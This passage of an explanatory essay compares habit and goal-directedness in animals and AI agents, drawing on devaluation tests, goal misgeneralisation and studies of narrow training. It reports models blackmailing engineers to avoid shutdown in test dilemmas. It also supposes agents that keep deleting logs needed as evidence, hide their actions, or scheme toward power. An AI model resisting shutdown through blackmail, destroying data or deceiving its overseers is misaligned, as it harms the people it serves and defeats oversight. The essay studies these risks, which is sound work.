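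Most of the models, all from early 2025 or earlier, scored below 1. They took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, even though most then chose worse blocks. A low score doesn't make them habitual, and a model with a well-practised routine for building towers could score 1 and still carry on building after the towers became worthless.

Another part of the study is closer to devaluation. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed worse when it was told in the prompt that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". This suggests that the model is somewhat sensitive to the outcome's value, although it may simply have responded to the discouraging tone.

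### Narrow learning and old goals

In 2022 two research groups, led by Shah and by Langosco, described "goal misgeneralisation", in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. For instance, if a game always puts a coin at the end of the level, an agent rewarded for reaching the coin might learn to run to the end. An agent that has learned this runs past the coin when someone moves it.

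People sometimes cite this as evidence of habit, but the agent could equally be pursuing a different outcome. Blocking the usual path would help distinguish the two, since an agent whose goal is to reach the end should look for another way there. A devaluation test would show whether the agent still went to the end after learning that it would be penalized there.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested 108 agents that had learned to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some trained on one object and others on two in succession. They offered each agent pairs of objects, many of them new to it. A ranking of the objects, inferred from some of an agent's choices, correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

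Such consistent preferences may not reflect goals, since an agent could show them just by approaching whatever most resembled its training object. Heyes and Dickinson's pigeon also consistently preferred the stimulus it pecked.

Agents were still somewhat attracted to features of the first object after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, agents learned less about the new feature, much as a rat learns less about a lever when the chamber already predicts food. Brown and Young built a model to explain these results, drawing on Rescorla's work.

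In Moskovitz and colleagues' navigation task, part of a network came closer to a habit. A cue indicated which of two places was the agent's goal, and one place was the goal more often in training. With the network intact, the agent followed the cue. After the researchers removed the control policy, leaving only the simple default, the agent went to the more common destination whatever the cue indicated. The default was insensitive to the current goal, but the researchers had deliberately favoured simplicity in training and had not loosened the link between action and reward.

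Language models can also learn behaviour that generalises little beyond situations like those they trained on. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in tests built on fictional ethical dilemmas, such as by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the tests improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise other people about ethical dilemmas generalised much better.

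The reasons given in the training examples seem to matter. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on examples of good responses reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, while adding ethical deliberation to those responses reduced it to 3%. Clauday also reports that 3 million tokens of advice on ethical dilemmas helped as much as 85 million tokens of training data that imitated the test.

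Narrow learning depends on the situation, as habit does, but it differs from habit in that a model could pursue an outcome flexibly within a narrow range of situations and ignore it elsewhere. Because these models learned from example responses, how tightly reward depended on their actions can't explain the difference between 15% and 3%.

### Whether varied training favours goals

Rats that earn a different food with each of two actions usually stay goal-directed, but Holland's rats formed habits when both actions earned the same food. Training an AI on many tasks may resemble the second case, because every task typically gives the same kind of reward, a number. If the analogy holds, training on many tasks would help prevent habits only if the tasks had different results and telling those results apart helped the network earn reward.

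Instructions can provide that reason. If one prompt asks for a short summary and the next asks for a detailed one, the value of a short answer changes. Like the changing display, this variation rewards a model for using information about what is wanted. Ordinary training on varied instructions should therefore favour sensitivity to devaluation, even where the checker is unreliable. This may be why GPT-OSS-20B mostly left the useless key alone.

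Varied training environments could also favour goals because goals are useful in more of them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) argues that a patchwork of narrow drives and rote behaviours does badly in unfamiliar training environments. Training would then strengthen more general motivations that already lead to good actions there. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, the patchwork might get almost as much reward.

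*Physics of RL* models this idea mathematically. On each attempt, a simulated system either reasons about how to get reward or uses a task-specific skill, and what it learns partly carries over to similar tasks. Reasoning about reward can become dominant if there are enough different tasks, even if it is rare at the start. If there are few, task-specific skills can become dominant instead, and in the extreme case the system memorises a good action for every situation.

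The result depends on assuming that reasoning about reward has an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the local skills do. Nobody has tested this in real language models. If it is true, varied training would reduce habits by making a system pursue reward, which may not be what its designers wanted.

### Whether habit-like systems would be safer

A system that only carries out trained behaviour has no goal that would give it a reason to deceive people or resist being shut down. It should also be fairly predictable if the situations it meets in use are much like those in training. These are real advantages over a capable system with a harmful goal.

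Habits persist after their results turn bad. Suppose a company trains an agent to delete old log files to free up disk space, and then tells it that investigators need the logs as evidence. A habit-like agent could read the message, describe it accurately and go on deleting. If 200 copies each deleted one file a minute, they would destroy 12,000 files in an hour. Since telling the agent about the change wouldn't stop it, someone would have to retrain it or block its access.

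A goal-directed agent would stop if it cared about what the company wanted. If it wanted the disk space for its own purposes, the news could give it a reason to delete the files faster or hide what it was doing. Passing a devaluation test shows that an agent takes an outcome's value into account, but the agent may not value the same things as the people using it.

Failing the test on a familiar task wouldn't rule out harmful goals either. Rats can press a lever partly from habit and partly for the food, and an AI system could also act from both habit and goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that a system scheming towards a long-term goal could still use fast, situation-specific rules for routine work. It might keep deleting files out of habit but plan carefully when it had a chance to gain power.
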